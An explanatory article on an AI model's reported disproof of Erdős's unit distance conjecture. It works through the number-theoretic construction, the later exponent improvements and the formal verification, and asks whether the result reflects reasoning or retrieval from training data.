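# What the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows about machine reasoning

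## The conjecture and what OpenAI announced

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n. On 20 May 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. The mathematicians who checked the proof agree that it is correct, but there is much less agreement about what it is evidence of. The model may have reasoned its way to a discovery, or it may have pieced together things it had absorbed from the literature, and it is unclear how much one can infer from a single theorem about what such systems can do in general.

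### The problem and its bounds

Mathematicians write u(n) for the largest number of pairs at distance 1 that n points can have. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, so u(3) = 3. Five points allow at most 7 pairs and nine points at most 18, according to MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, which lists exact values up to n = 21. For larger n, exact values are too hard to find, so mathematicians study how fast u(n) grows.

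In simple patterns, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows in proportion to n, the number of points. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 has about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points. With nine points, a row has 8 pairs and a three-by-three grid has 12, both well short of the best possible 18.

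Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* illustrates this with a spacing of 1/5. A point's neighbours at distance 1 are then the points five steps away along a row or column and those three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours instead of 4. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But with a finer spacing the neighbours are more steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid. On a 16-by-16 grid, the 1/5 spacing gives 976 pairs and the 1/√65 spacing only 912. By choosing the spacing carefully as n grows, Erdős got at least n^(1+C/log log n) pairs, for some positive constant C. The exponent is a little above 1 and falls towards 1 extremely slowly, because log log n (the natural logarithm taken twice) is about 2.6 for a million points and only about 5.4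 for 10^100 points.

He also proved an upper bound. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two places, so any two points in the set share at most two neighbours, meaning points at distance 1 from both. If a typical point has k neighbours, it is a shared neighbour for about k²/2 pairs of points, and all n points together account for about nk²/2. But the set has only about n²/2 pairs, and each can be counted at most twice. So k is at most of order √n, and u(n) is at most of order n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this bound to order n^(4/3) in 1984. Nobody has improved that exponent since, and the disproof did not change it.

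Erdős guessed that u(n) lies near the bottom of this range. The unit distance conjecture is that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. This means that for any fixed exponent c above 1, such as 1.001, no arrangement of n points has as many as n^c unit pairs once n is large enough.

A stronger version of the conjecture states that, for some constant C, u(n) is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for all large n. This would make Erdős's grid essentially the best arrangement. The plain version could be true without the stronger one, for example if u(n) grew like n^(1+1/√(log log n)).

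Writers disagree about which version Erdős stated in 1946. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), attributes the plain version to Erdős's paper of that year. OpenAI's paper with the proof, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, gives the strong version, as do the notes to Morrison's formal statement of the result in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. Nine outside mathematicians wrote a paper to accompany the announcement, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026). In it, Thomas Bloom writes that Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof of the plain version and had raised this to $500 by 1995.

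OpenAI gave its model the strong version. Refuting it required only a construction that eventually beats the bound for every constant C. The model proved a stronger result that refutes both versions: for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs. The proof did not give a value for δ, but Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, soon showed that δ = 0.014 works.

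### Why most experts believed the conjecture

The most obvious reason to believe the conjecture was that it had stood for eighty years. The dated table of bounds in *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists only one lower bound from before May 2026, Erdős's own. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, wrote in the companion paper that it would be fair to say every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But Bloom points out in the same paper that Erdős consistently believed the conjecture, so most of the effort probably went into proving it. If few people were looking for a counterexample, the failure to find one is weaker evidence that the conjecture was true.

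Erdős had also asked how few different distances n points can have between them, and the unit distance conjecture implies an answer. If n points have only m different distances, then n(n − 1)/2 pairs share m values, so some distance must occur at least n(n − 1)/(2m) times. Rescale the picture so that this distance is 1. If the conjecture holds, the distance occurs at most n^(1+o(1)) times, so m must be at least n^(1−o(1)). In other words, n points always have at least n different distances, up to a factor smaller than any power of n. In 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved that this is true, with a bound of order n/log n. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, admits in the Alon and colleagues paper that their result had helped to convince him that the conjecture was probably true too. The inference was weak, because false statements often have true consequences.

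The third piece of evidence came from changing what "distance" means. A norm is a rule for measuring length, and ordinary distance is only one of many. Others replace the round unit circle with a different symmetric convex curve, and Erdős's question makes sense for all of them. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann (2023), in *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms*, which came out in a journal in 2025, proved that for almost all norms on the plane, n points have at most n log₂ n unit pairs. That is comfortably within the conjectured limit. ("Almost all" has a technical sense here: the exceptions form what topologists call a meagre set.)

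Ordinary distance was already one of the exceptions to the theorem, because Erdős's grid from 1946 eventually has more than n log₂ n unit pairs. The proof treats each unit pair as an arrow of length 1 from one point to the other. It shows that if a set has more than n log₂ n unit pairs, many of these arrows must be sums of fractional multiples of a few others. This does not happen in a typical norm, but it is very common with ordinary distance. For example, all 12 arrows in the 1/5 grid are combinations of two, one pointing right and one pointing up, with coefficients such as 3/5 and 4/5. Pavel Valtr had also shown that a particular norm can have far more unit pairs than a typical one, by constructing a norm with no straight segments in its unit circle for which the number reaches order n^(4/3). The theorem was therefore rather poor evidence about the norm Erdős had asked about, even though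 it was good evidence about norms in general.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it write. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work on a problem in writing before it answers. That working text is its chain of thought. Test-time compute is the amount of computation a model uses on one problem after training; more of it usually means a longer chain of thought or more attempts. The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. It matters here because the model may have learned from anything published before then.

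OpenAI (2026) described the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company said that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built software around it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. It had run the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" to see whether advanced models could contribute to research. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom began collecting such problems for his own use in early 2023 and put them on the website erdosproblems.com. The unit distance problem is number 90 there. In April 2026, a month before the announcement, Bloom listed it among his ten top Erdős problems, partly to counter the impression that AI was solving only problems nobody had cared about.

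According to the proof paper, another AI system wrote the prompt, which OpenAI printed in full. The prompt contains the strong version of the conjecture, an instruction to prove or disprove it, and a warning that partial progress does not count. It does not favour either answer or suggest a method. People at OpenAI began reading the model's output closely only after an automated grading system had rated it very likely correct. OpenAI also printed the model's final answer word for word. It is about three pages long and already contains the whole argument, which replaces Erdős's square grid with a many-dimensional lattice projected onto the plane.

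In a footnote to the companion paper, Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "One shot" means that a single run produced the full argument, without a person going back and forth with the model. It does not mean that OpenAI ran the model only once, and the announcement doesn't give the number of earlier runs. According to Gasarch, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published the day after the announcement, put the successful query about two weeks earlier and described hundreds of pages of working.

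Those pages are the main thing OpenAI withheld. It published an abridged chain of thought, and Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original. The announcement also leaves out the model's name, training data and training cutoff. OpenAI didn't say how many problems were in the collection or how the model did on the rest.

### Five claims that reports ran together

News of the result tended to arrive as a single claim, roughly that an AI had made a mathematical discovery by itself. It contains at least five:

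1. The proof is correct.
2. The result is new.
3. The model found it unaided.
4. The model found it by reasoning and not by retrieval, meaning that it did not reproduce something already in its training data or in text it had searched.
5. The result shows general ability.

The claim that the proof is correct depends least on OpenAI's word, because anyone with the right background can read the proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto whom the company asked to check it, wrote that it did not take him long to be convinced. The nine mathematicians then published a shorter proof, and Sawin went through the argument again to sharpen each step.

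The theorem was new, since no one had published a counterexample before. It is harder to say whether the argument was new, because the companion paper traces its crucial ideas to earlier number theorists. Computational Complexity reasonably summarizes this as a case where the ideas existed but the right combination was hard to find.

Within days, people disputed whether the model had worked unaided. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argued that the proof should be called AI-assisted. Gasarch thought there might be a continuum, but settled on "AI-generated" because he trusted the nine mathematicians. They are good witnesses to the mathematics but weaker ones to how the proof came about, because OpenAI brought them in only after it existed. The company's account supports the claim that people chose the problems, built the grading system, checked the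 answer and rewrote it, but supplied no mathematical ideas before the model had finished.

Even a correct, new and unaided proof could be a case of retrieval. If somebody had once sketched the key idea in obscure notes that ended up in the training data, the model could have proved an unpublished theorem without help, but the discovery would belong to whoever wrote the notes. OpenAI argued that mathematics is a clear test of reasoning because a long argument only works if it holds together from beginning to end. But a copied proof holds together as well as an original one. Telling them apart requires knowing what the model was trained on and how it arrived at the proof, so the missing training data and the unedited chain of thought matter most here.

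In its broadest claim, OpenAI suggested that the same skills, such as keeping a complicated argument coherent and connecting distant fields, would be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. One theorem is limited evidence for that, particularly without the results on the other problems. In May 2026, Gasarch described two possible futures, and the proof alone could not show which would happen. In one, such results stay rare because this was a "perfect storm" in which an interesting problem happened to have a counterexample and the mathematics for it was already worked out. In the other, AI help becomes so easy to get that mathematicians ask for it before thinking very hard themselves.

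## How the counterexample works

Erdős's grid and the model's construction both get many unit distances by factoring numbers. The grid uses whole numbers and the square root of −1, while the model's construction uses much larger number systems.

### Erdős's grid as arithmetic

The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They form a square grid with spacing 1 when plotted in the plane. The length of a + bi is √(a² + b²), and multiplying two Gaussian integers multiplies their lengths. So one can find all the grid points at distance √65 from the origin by factoring 65, without searching the grid.

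The number 5 is not prime among the Gaussian integers, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Likewise, 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The two factors of each number are conjugates, which differ only in the sign of i and have the same length. Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a number of squared length 65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and 4² + 7² = 8² + 1² = 65. The other two choices give the mirror images, 4 − 7i and 8 + i. Rotating any of these four numbers by 90, 180 or 270 degrees doesn't change its length, so there are 16 in all. Each point well inside the grid with spacing 1/√65 therefore has 16 neighbours at distance 1.

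Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 can be factored in this way. With k such primes, there are 2^k ways to choose one factor of each, and the quarter turns raise the total to 4·2^k points on one circle. The primes 5, 13 and 17, whose product is 1,105, give 32 points, and adding the prime 29 gives 64.

A larger circle needs a larger grid. If m is the product of the primes, the side of the grid must be a few times √m, so the number of points, n, is roughly m. The kth prime of this type is of order k log k, so log m is about k log k, and k is about log n/log log n. Each point then has about 2^k neighbours, which is n^(c/log log n) for a constant c. This is Erdős's bound. When n falls between the sizes of two suitable grids, *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances* adds spare points to the smaller grid, which doesn't remove any unit distances.

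With this method, each doubling of the number of neighbours multiplies the number of points by a larger factor: 5 for the first prime, then 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on. If the factor stayed at some fixed number P, then k doublings would take about n = P^k points, each point would have 2^k = n^(log 2/log P) neighbours, and the conjecture would be false. Using 5 repeatedly doesn't achieve this, because there are only k + 1 ways to build a number of squared length 5^k from the factors of 5, far fewer than 2^k when k is large. For k = 2, the three ways are (2 + i)², (2 + i)(2 − i) and (2 − i)², which with the quarter turns give the 12 neighbours in the grid with spacing 1/5.

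### Larger number systems

A number field extends the rational numbers by adding roots of polynomials. Its degree is the number of rational coefficients needed to specify an element. Adding i gives a field of degree 2, and adding both i and √3 gives one of degree 4, because each element has the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3. A number field has its own integers, which play the same role in it as whole numbers do in the rationals.

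In this field of degree 4, the prime 13 has four factors instead of two. They form two conjugate pairs, so there are 2² = 4 ways to choose one factor from each pair. In a field of degree 2f, a prime has at most 2f factors, and it "splits completely" when it has that many. A single prime can then give f conjugate pairs and 2^f choices.

The mathematician Terence Tao analyses the old and new constructions with the same rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. If the primes are all of size about P, each of the n points has about n^(log 2/log P) neighbours, whatever the degree of the field. Erdős kept the degree fixed and multiplied more and more primes together, so P had to grow. The new construction keeps the primes fixed and increases the degree instead. If nothing were lost, the prime 13 would give about n^1.27 unit distances, and 5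 would give about n^1.43, which is impossible because the exponent can't exceed 4/3. So there must be substantial losses, and most of the proof is about limiting them.

One complication is that the integers of a larger field don't form a grid in the plane. The number 2 − √3 is about 0.27, and its powers approach zero, so even a small disc contains infinitely many of the field's integers. But √3 and −√3 both solve x² = 3, so we can equally well replace √3 with −√3. This turns 2 − √3 into 2 + √3, which is about 3.73, and its powers grow instead of shrinking.

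Mathematicians call each such reading an embedding of the field into the complex numbers. The fields in this proof have degree 2f and contain i, so their embeddings come in f conjugate pairs. Choosing one embedding from each pair gives f complex numbers for each element, which are used as the coordinates of a point. These points form a lattice, a regular pattern with a minimum spacing, in a space of f complex dimensions. Any one coordinate determines the others, so distinct points stay distinct when a finite piece of the lattice is projected to the plane by keeping only the first coordinate of each point.

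### Why many arrows force many unit distances

An arrow is a lattice vector whose coordinates all have absolute value exactly 1. The construction uses only the lattice points whose coordinates are all at most R in absolute value. If a point's coordinates are all at most R − 1 in absolute value, adding an arrow gives another point in the set and moves the first coordinate by a distance of exactly 1 in the plane. So each of these inner points has at least as many neighbours at distance 1 as there are arrows.

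In high dimensions, though, most of the set is close to its boundary. The inner part takes up only (1 − 1/R)^(2f) of the volume, which is 1/4^f when R = 2. There must be enough arrows to make up for this.

Lemma 2.1 in Alon and colleagues gives the exact requirement. Suppose there are at least u^f arrows, and that every nonzero lattice vector has some coordinate of absolute value at least s. Let V be the volume of one cell of the lattice, and let v = V^(1/f)/s². Then, for any R of at least 2, one can position the lattice so that

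- the number of points is at most (9R²/s²)^f, and
- twice the number of unit pairs is at least (πuR²/(4vs²))^f.

A packing argument limits the number of points. Discs of radius s/2 around each point in every coordinate give regions that don't overlap, so only a certain number of them fit. The bound on pairs comes from averaging over shifts of the lattice. The average number of lattice points in the inner region is the region's volume divided by V, so at least one shift puts that many or more inside it.

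By these two bounds, the number of unit pairs grows faster than the number of points if πu/(4v) > 9, or equivalently u > 36v/π. Both bounds are fixed numbers raised to the power f, so they give the same exponent for every f, apart from the harmless factor of 2. If there are lattices in which f grows while u, v and s stay fixed, then there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with n^(1+ε) unit pairs, for one fixed ε > 0.

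### Where the arrows come from

Dividing a complex number α by its conjugate ᾱ always gives a number of absolute value 1. For instance, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is one of the arrows in Erdős's grid with spacing 1/5. Many numbers α with different quotients α/ᾱ therefore give many arrows. The quotients also need a common denominator D, so that they all belong to the lattice made by dividing the field's integers by D, which has spacing at least s = 1/D.

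A prime p that splits completely has f conjugate pairs of factors. For each pair, we can use one factor a times and its conjugate k − a times, where a is any integer from 0 to k. This gives k + 1 choices for each pair and (k + 1)^f altogether.

Each choice would give a number in the Gaussian integers, but it may not in other fields, because factorisation into primes can fail to be unique. If one adds √−5 to the rationals, for example, 6 is both 2·3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be factored further. Nineteenth-century number theorists restored unique factorisation by factoring ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a set of the field's integers that behaves like the set of all multiples of some number, although there may be no such number in the field. Every ideal factors uniquely into prime ideals, and the "factors" of p are prime ideals of this kind.

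Two ideals are in the same class if multiplying one by a number from the field gives the other. The number of classes, called the class number h, is always finite.

Lemma 2.2 in the companion paper uses the pigeonhole principle. The (k + 1)^f ideals fall into h classes, so some class contains at least (k + 1)^f/h of them. Each comparison between a fixed ideal in that class and another ideal in it gives a number α, and α/ᾱ is an arrow. Different ideals give different arrows because ideals factor uniquely, so there are at least (k + 1)^f/h arrows. All the arrows have p^(2k) as a common denominator.

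This argument gives numbers with absolute value 1 in one coordinate, but Lemma 2.1 needs absolute value 1 in every coordinate, which an ordinary number field doesn't guarantee. For example, the equation x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 = 0 has two solutions on the unit circle and two real solutions, about 1.72 and 0.58, so a root has absolute value 1 under some embeddings but not others. Adding such a number could carry a point out of the chosen region. In a CM field, an element with absolute value 1 in one embedding has absolute value 1 in all of them. The proof constructs a CM field by starting with a totally real field, whose embeddings contain only real numbers, and adding i.

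### Why the degree has to grow and the root discriminant must not

The degree of the field has to grow, because with a fixed degree the method only gives Erdős's bound again. According to *What's new*, any field of fixed degree containing more than the rationals would work as well as the Gaussian integers, but none can make the constant c in n^(1+c/log log n) greater than log 2.

The benefit could disappear if the class number h grew too fast, leaving few arrows in any one class, or if the lattice became too thinly spread. The field's discriminant controls both problems. For a CM field of degree 2f, a cell in the lattice of its integers has volume 2^(−f) times the square root of the discriminant's absolute value. The class number is at most that absolute value if the degree is at least 4.

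The root discriminant is the absolute value of the discriminant raised to the power 1/degree. It measures how thinly the integers are spread, adjusted for the size of the field. If it is at most r in every field used, the discriminant is at most r^(2f). There are then at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f arrows, and v is at most r/2. The condition u > 36v/π becomes

k + 1 > 18r³/π.

The degree doesn't appear here, so if r is the same for all the fields, one value of k and one denominator p^(2k) work for all of them.

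A simpler family of fields comes from adding i to the rationals, then the square roots of more and more primes. Each new square root doubles the degree but also raises the root discriminant. Tao's post describes a construction of this type, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, that gives n^(1+c/log log log n) unit pairs. For large n, this exceeds the count from Erdős's grid by enough to refute the strong version of the conjecture. It doesn't refute the plain version, because log log log n tends to infinity and so the exponent falls towards 1.

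### An endless supply of fields

The proof needs infinitely many totally real fields of growing degree, with one bound on all their root discriminants and one prime that splits completely in all of them.

A prime ramifies in a field if one of its factors is repeated, as happens to 2 in the Gaussian integers, where 2 = −i(1 + i)². Only ramified primes divide the discriminant. The construction therefore uses a tower of fields, each containing the one before, in which only primes from a fixed finite set of odd primes may ramify. If the degrees are powers of 2, each ramified prime p contributes a factor of at most p to the root discriminant, so the root discriminant of every field in the tower is at most the product of the chosen primes. Adding i at the end multiplies the root discriminant by at most 2.

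The proof still has to show that the tower is infinite. It is a class field tower, so it is infinite if its Galois group, the group of symmetries of all its fields taken together, is infinite.

One can describe a group by its generators, which are elements that combine to produce all the others, and its relations, which are equations that the generators satisfy. The rotations of a hexagon have one generator, a sixth of a turn, and one relation, which says that six of these turns are the same as doing nothing. Without the relation, the group would be infinite. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that if a finite group has d generators and its size is a power of a prime, it needs more than d²/4 relations. A group of the relevant type with d²/4 relations or fewer must therefore be infinite.

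A separate method makes a prime split completely throughout the tower. Each factor of an unramified prime corresponds to a symmetry called a Frobenius element, and the prime splits completely exactly when that symmetry is the identity. Adding the relation "this element equals the identity" therefore forces the prime to split completely. For the group in the companion paper, this requires one relation per prime, and it adds no generators as long as the prime already splits in the bottom layer of the tower. Number theorists had used this method before.

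Alon and colleagues give an example in which the ramified primes are 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The bottom layer comes from adding √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33 to the rationals. The primes 3, 7 and 11 appear only in the products 3·7 and 3·11, because adding √3 by itself would make 2 ramify. The five square roots are independent, so they give the group five generators.

The prime that has to split is 101. It leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, as Erdős's primes did. It also splits in the bottom layer, because 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 are all remainders of squares on division by 101 (for example, 18² = 324 = 3·101 + 21). Shafarevich's earlier work shows that there are at most five relations before the splitting condition, and requiring 101 to split adds at most one more. Six is below the Golod-Shafarevich theorem's limit of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite. Requiring a second prime to split would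 raise the bound to seven, and the theorem would no longer guarantee an infinite tower.

### Why the exponent is so close to 1

In this example r = 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 = 510,510. k + 1 must be greater than 18r³/π, or about 7.6·10^17, and the companion paper takes it to be the next whole number. The common denominator of the arrows is then 101^(2k), which has about 3·10^18 digits. The paper's formula gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24·10^−38.

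The part of the exponent above 1 is a fraction whose numerator is the logarithm of the ratio of k + 1 to the threshold. Since k + 1 exceeds the threshold of about 7.6·10^17 by less than 1, that logarithm is only about 9·10^−19. The denominator, which reflects how many points the construction uses, is about 1.4·10^19.

Doubling k + 1 raises the numerator to log 2, about 0.69, while the denominator only doubles. The excess becomes about 2.5·10^−20, some 400 quadrillion times larger. This is nearly the largest excess the method can give, because the extra points needed for a larger k soon outweigh the gain. Tuning k was unnecessary in the companion paper, since any fixed excess above zero disproves the conjecture.

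The figure of 6.24·10^−38 belongs to the human mathematicians' simplified proof, not to the model's.

### How the model's proof differed

The model's proof takes a large number t of split primes and uses each one once, which gives 2^(tf) choices. After reading the proof, Will Sawin suggested using just one prime. The companion paper, which he co-wrote, does this with high powers of that prime's factors.

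Using many split primes made it harder to balance relations against ramified primes. In the final answer that OpenAI printed, the tower starts from a field F of degree 3, built using ℓ ramified primes. Nothing ramifies further above F, so the root discriminant stays the same all the way up. The Galois group has d generators, with d at least ℓ − 1. Each split prime has three factors in F and therefore adds three relations. The model set t, the number of split primes, to about d²/100. This adds about 3d²/100 relations and keeps the total well below the limit of d²/4 when d is large.

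The gain per unit of f is 2^t, where t grows at least as fast as a constant times ℓ². The loss from the class number is only exponential in ℓ log ℓ, so the gain exceeds the loss once ℓ is large enough. The model never picked a particular ℓ. Alon and colleagues call the argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, because an existing theorem allows arbitrarily many split primes without increasing the number of ramified ones.

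The model also used a tower whose degrees over F are powers of 3. The companion paper uses powers of 2, a change that Sawin credits to Victor Wang, another of its authors. Alon and colleagues write that the model's reason for using 3 is unclear, though they mention a line in its chain of thought about "nuisances" with 2. The model was a little more specific in its final answer, where it wrote that the choice "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues". An embedding can only change from real to complex if the Galois group contains a symmetry of order 2, and a group whose size is a power of 3 has none, so the fields in a 3-tower stay totally real automatically. A 2-tower needs this as an extra condition, which turned out to be easy to impose.

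### Better exponents

Sawin obtained the exponent 1.014 by reworking nearly every step. The largest waste he identified was the requirement that primes split completely. Small primes are the most useful, but a prime has to split in the bottom layer of the tower before it can be made to split higher up, and the smallest primes that split in the bottom layer tend to become exponentially large as the set of ramified primes grows. Sawin allowed primes to split less than completely by setting the square of a Frobenius element, rather than the element itself, equal to the identity, which let him use the primes 2, 3 and 5.

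He used the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43 to define the tower and 22 primes to supply the arrows. Instead of a single power near 10^18, he used powers ranging from 50 for the prime 2 down to 6 for the largest primes. These choices left no slack in the Golod-Shafarevich condition, with 36 on both sides. He also replaced the class number with the relative class number, which is smaller and had a sharper bound available. The excess was 3.882/275.055, or about 0.0141.

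Sawin had not tried very hard to optimise these choices, and others soon did. Emmerich (2026) treated the choices as an integer optimisation problem in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*. With Sawin's 13 primes, an evolutionary search that took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer raised the exponent to 1.0152. Allowing 67 ramified primes raised it to 1.031.

People on mathematics forums raised the bound further by changing the argument as well as the numbers. The table in *Erdős unit distance exponent* credits a contributor named Naslund with 1.03583 in late May 2026, from a mixture of human work and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but marks it as unverified. Tao still gave it as the best known value in early July, although Emmerich mentions June forum posts that reported more than 1.036.

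Sawin proved that his way of combining lattices with the pigeonhole argument can't give an exponent above about 1.243, even if the relative class number were always 1. Tao points out that the upper bound of 4/3 on the exponent is hard to lower because order n^(4/3) pairs do occur if one replaces the unit circle in the problem with a parabola. Any proof of a better upper bound would have to use some property of circles that parabolas lack.

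### Who and what checked the proof

After checking the proof themselves, OpenAI's staff sent a rewritten draft to outside mathematicians. Litt writes in the companion paper that they approached him because he knew the relevant number theory, particularly infinite class field towers. The paper's nine authors didn't all check the same things. Gowers, for instance, writes that he doesn't have the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. But the group wrote out a complete proof of its own, which is stronger evidence than approving someone else's.

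Wang notes that the simplified version of the proof takes a few pages and assumes only about a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. He adds that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the proof had been longer.

Others have checked the result with formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a program can verify every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should and that any theorem assumed without proof is stated correctly. The Lean proofs of this result differ in which version of the conjecture they refute and in how much they assume.

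The formalisation closest to the model's proof appeared eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes 33,087 lines of Lean, written by the company's AI system Aleph Prover, for the full theorem with n^(1+δ) unit pairs. The proof assumes two textbook results that the system did not formalise, the Golod-Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations. Together they make the tower infinite, and mathematicians have relied on both since the 1960s. A bigger risk was that the system might state them wrongly. Kevin Buzzard, one of the outside reviewers, found errors in the statements after the first round, and Aleph Prover corrected them in the second.

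Morrison had set the same n^(1+δ) theorem as a public Lean challenge, which was still listed as unsolved in mid-June. Logical Intelligence's conditional proof presumably didn't count as a solution.

A complete Lean proof does exist for a weaker theorem. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalises a one-page argument by L. Alpöge, using fields built from i and many square roots. The theorem is that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+C/log log n) unit pairs. This refutes the strong version of the conjecture but does not settle the plain version. OpenAI's prompt contained the strong version, so Alpöge's argument would have fully answered it.

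A group of AI systems from Anthropic, Harmonic and OpenAI produced this formal proof in one working day, on 11 June 2026. It uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A separate project, *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, lets a reader confirm this by reading one short file containing the definitions and the theorem, without trusting the proof code.

The strong version of the conjecture has a complete formal refutation, while the formal refutation of the plain version depends on two established theorems and the experts' reading of them. Both versions are false beyond serious doubt. But Lean accepts copied proofs as well as original ones, so this checking doesn't help establish where the argument came from.

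## What retrieval, recombination and reasoning mean

A model can find a correct proof by recalling it, by rewording a known one, by combining known results, by trying things until something passes a check, or by working out what the problem requires. The finished proof may look the same whichever way the model found it.

### Five routes to a proof

Retrieval means reproducing an argument that somebody has already written down. In verbatim recall, a model repeats a proof word for word from its training data. A model can also restate a known argument, perhaps with different notation, in a different order or in another language. Copying an argument from a web page that the model finds while it works is also retrieval.

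Recombination means joining known results into an argument that nobody had written down. Suppose one paper proves that A implies B, and another, in a different field, proves that B implies C. A model that has learned both results might be the first to write that A implies C. Scientific American described the unit distance result in roughly this way, as a straightforward approach that used existing tools but that no human had tried.

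Blind generate-and-check search produces one candidate after another and keeps whichever passes a test. It is blind because neither the problem nor earlier failures affect which candidate comes next. A thief who tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock is searching this way.

Reasoning, short for inference guided by the problem, means choosing each step because of what the problem requires and what earlier steps have established. In the unit distance proof, for example, a large class number would cancel the gain from the split primes. This is a reason to look for fields with a bounded root discriminant, and therefore to try class field towers. A proof can present its steps in this order even if its author found them another way.

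The five routes predict different things, at least roughly:

| Route | What a literature search finds | If someone alters the problem | What failed attempts look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The same text | The old proof comes back, or nothing does | Garbled copies of one proof |
| Retrieval in other words | The same argument | Success only if the old argument still applies | The known argument with mistakes in it |
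| Recombination | The parts but not the whole | Success if known results still cover the new version | Known results that don't fit together |
| Blind search | Possibly nothing | About the same chance as before | Unrelated to one another, and no closer over time |
| Guided inference | Usually some of the parts | The proof changes where the problem did | Partial progress that later steps build on |

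Retrieval, recombination and reasoning overlap in practice. Any number theorist writing out the unit distance proof would cite the Golod-Shafarevich theorem from memory, and nobody would conclude that they weren't reasoning. Every proof recombines known words, and nearly every proof uses known lemmas, so calling a proof a recombination is not very informative unless one says what the parts were, how large they were, and how much work remained once they were available.

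Recombination is also compatible with reasoning. "Recombination" describes the parts that went into a proof, while "guided inference" describes how the author chose those parts. One mathematician might see that a theorem from another field removes the obstacle in a proof, while another might try theorems at random until one worked. Both would produce a recombination, but only the first would have reasoned their way to it.

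The boundary between search and reasoning isn't sharp either, since mathematicians try many things that fail. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". Each extra step multiplies the number of possibilities, which soon becomes unmanageable. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible texts of 100 words, a figure that *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses for conversations. For texts of 1,000 words, which isn't long for a proof, there are 10^4,000 possibilities.

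So nobody will find a proof of that length by blind search through words. A successful search needs some guidance, but the guidance needn't come from the problem. A language model has learned what proofs usually look like, and this alone rules out nearly all of the 10^4,000 texts. The model could then produce many plausible proofs with little regard to the problem's particular difficulties and leave a grader to pick out the one that works.

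### How researchers measure memorisation

Machine-learning researchers have defined memorisation more precisely, but for passages of text, not for ideas. Their definitions rely on counting tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

A passage from the training data is extractable if some prompt, usually the passage's own opening, gets the model to produce the rest. If the passage is long and distinctive, this is good evidence that the model has stored it. Short passages can be misleading, because a capable model can guess predictable text it has never seen.

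*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, the openings of Wikipedia passages. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for about 7.5% of the passages in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages that were not in that data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably good guesses.

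They also tried an existing method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation. It worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text that the model can't have seen.

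Another common test looks for shared n-grams, or runs of n tokens. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) counted a passage as part of the training data if it shared at least one n-gram with that data. They then tested whether a model could complete passages that shared none.

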